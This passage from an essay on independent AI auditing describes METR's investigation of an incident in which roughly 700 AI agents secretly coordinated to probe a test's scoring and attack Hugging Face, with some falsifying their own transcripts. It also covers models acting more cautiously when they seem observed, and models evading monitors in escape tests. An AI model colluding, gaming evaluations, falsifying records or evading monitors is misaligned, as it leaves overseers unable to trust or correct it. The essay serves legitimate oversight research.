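The team was more thorough in checking whether it had the right transcripts. On its first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team took 100 random messages and used software to look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the software found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

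OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the software found a likely author for 99. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity. That conclusion is reasonable, though one miss in 100 is also consistent with a share slightly below 95%.

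The extra records changed the findings. On the third visit the team learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, so the team designed a new one, which led the team to at least 96 cases, or about 7% of the transcripts. The true figure is probably higher, because the new search missed several cases that the team found in other ways. The report would have included none of this if the investigation had ended after the planned two days.

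### How sure METR was

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test calculated scores, rather than to steal the answers. Three to six agents briefly considered alerting a person, but none did.

These findings are not equally certain. The agents almost certainly communicated, because their messages survive. The figure of 700 comes from one of the software searches and could be wrong by an unknown amount. The conclusion about motives depends on the agents' written reasoning and on which passages the software selected. METR found no agent that had erased earlier parts of its transcript, but it acknowledges that a successful attempt might have left no trace.

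METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings on simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. It thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the software's mistakes, but says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the software. Both claims are convincing, and together they suggest that giving the investigators more time would have improved the report more than giving them more software.

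### Automated audits before release

Developers use similar software to test their own models before release, such as Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and a language model plays the user and simulates any software the situation requires. It adapts during the conversation to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. An automated grader scores the conversation for problems such as deception, and researchers can read the conversations with the worst scores. They would also have to read a random sample of the others to learn what the grader missed.

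An outside evaluator can provide a better check by searching for failures independently. METR's assessment at OpenAI will include failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. If, for example, METR found 20 failures in the training run and OpenAI's monitors had flagged 12 of them, the monitors would seem to catch about 60% of the failures METR can find. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

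### Models that react to who is asking

An automated audit is also less informative if a model behaves differently during a test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

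A small average effect can still matter for rare failures. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2% of conversations with ordinary users but in only 1% when the user appears to be a company employee. Auditors who appear to be employees would then measure half the rate for ordinary users. They could test for this by repeating tasks under both identities, but they would need about 2,300 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

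Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real conversations don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples of ordinary use, which can show whether test results are realistic, and tests, which can explore situations that haven't happened yet.

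### Reasoning that nobody can read

Auditors could also lose much of the evidence METR relied on in its investigation. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests where models were instructed to escape, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older models did.

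The agents' written reasoning was especially important to METR's conclusion about their motives, because it would have been much harder to tell from their actions alone whether they were seeking the answers or information about the scoring. The Institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If it would not be, almost every other automated check the company runs would be weaker.

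### The dispute over embedding

The critics mainly worry about capture, in which evaluators come to share the interests or outlook of the company they examine. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and invitations to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

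In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the problem existed before METR embedded staff. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that it has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The point about authority is the strongest. Bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators, have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

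Critics also distrust redaction. Amodei has said Anthropic can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already given up too much.

Supporters answer that outsiders without access to staff and records can't check much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all the models it uses internally. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because embedded evaluation is now part of its work.

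The two sides agree more than they appear to. Chiodo says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that without it a million documents are useless. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. The two sides disagree mainly about whether evaluators can get close enough to understand a company and still criticise it. It would help to rotate staff regularly and to have colleagues who have never worked on site review the conclusions.

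### The evidence so far

METR has criticised Anthropic publicly more than once. In May 2026, before the new arrangement, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic on one point after receiving much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) accepted the company's judgement that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is some evidence against capture, though office friendships would probably take longer than a few weeks to affect anyone's judgement.

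The same review supports the case for access. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have learned from it how close the estimate was to two.

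In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also from 5 November, the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR listed important evidence it could discuss and important evidence it couldn't, so readers know that much of the case is missing but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

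Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a safety reason, since the company has called for slower progress, but a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors. Edwards was right to expect that commercial interests would be hard to separate from other motives. An independent reader with access to the full report, such as a regulator, could at least judge whether each redaction was necessary.

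METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. These redactions seem to have done less damage than the ones at Anthropic.

METR's report on that attack also contains the clearest evidence for the critics. The investigators write that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still faces pressure when its next investigation depends on the company's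 goodwill.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the pressure changed the report, because OpenAI gave several rounds of feedback before publication and the earlier drafts are private. To make this measurable, evaluators could give a third party a sealed copy of their first complete draft before the company sees it. The third party could later compare it with the published version and report whether any conclusion had become milder without new evidence. Apollo Research and Transluce could do this with their first reports from OpenAI, if OpenAI agreed to let them share a copy outside the company.
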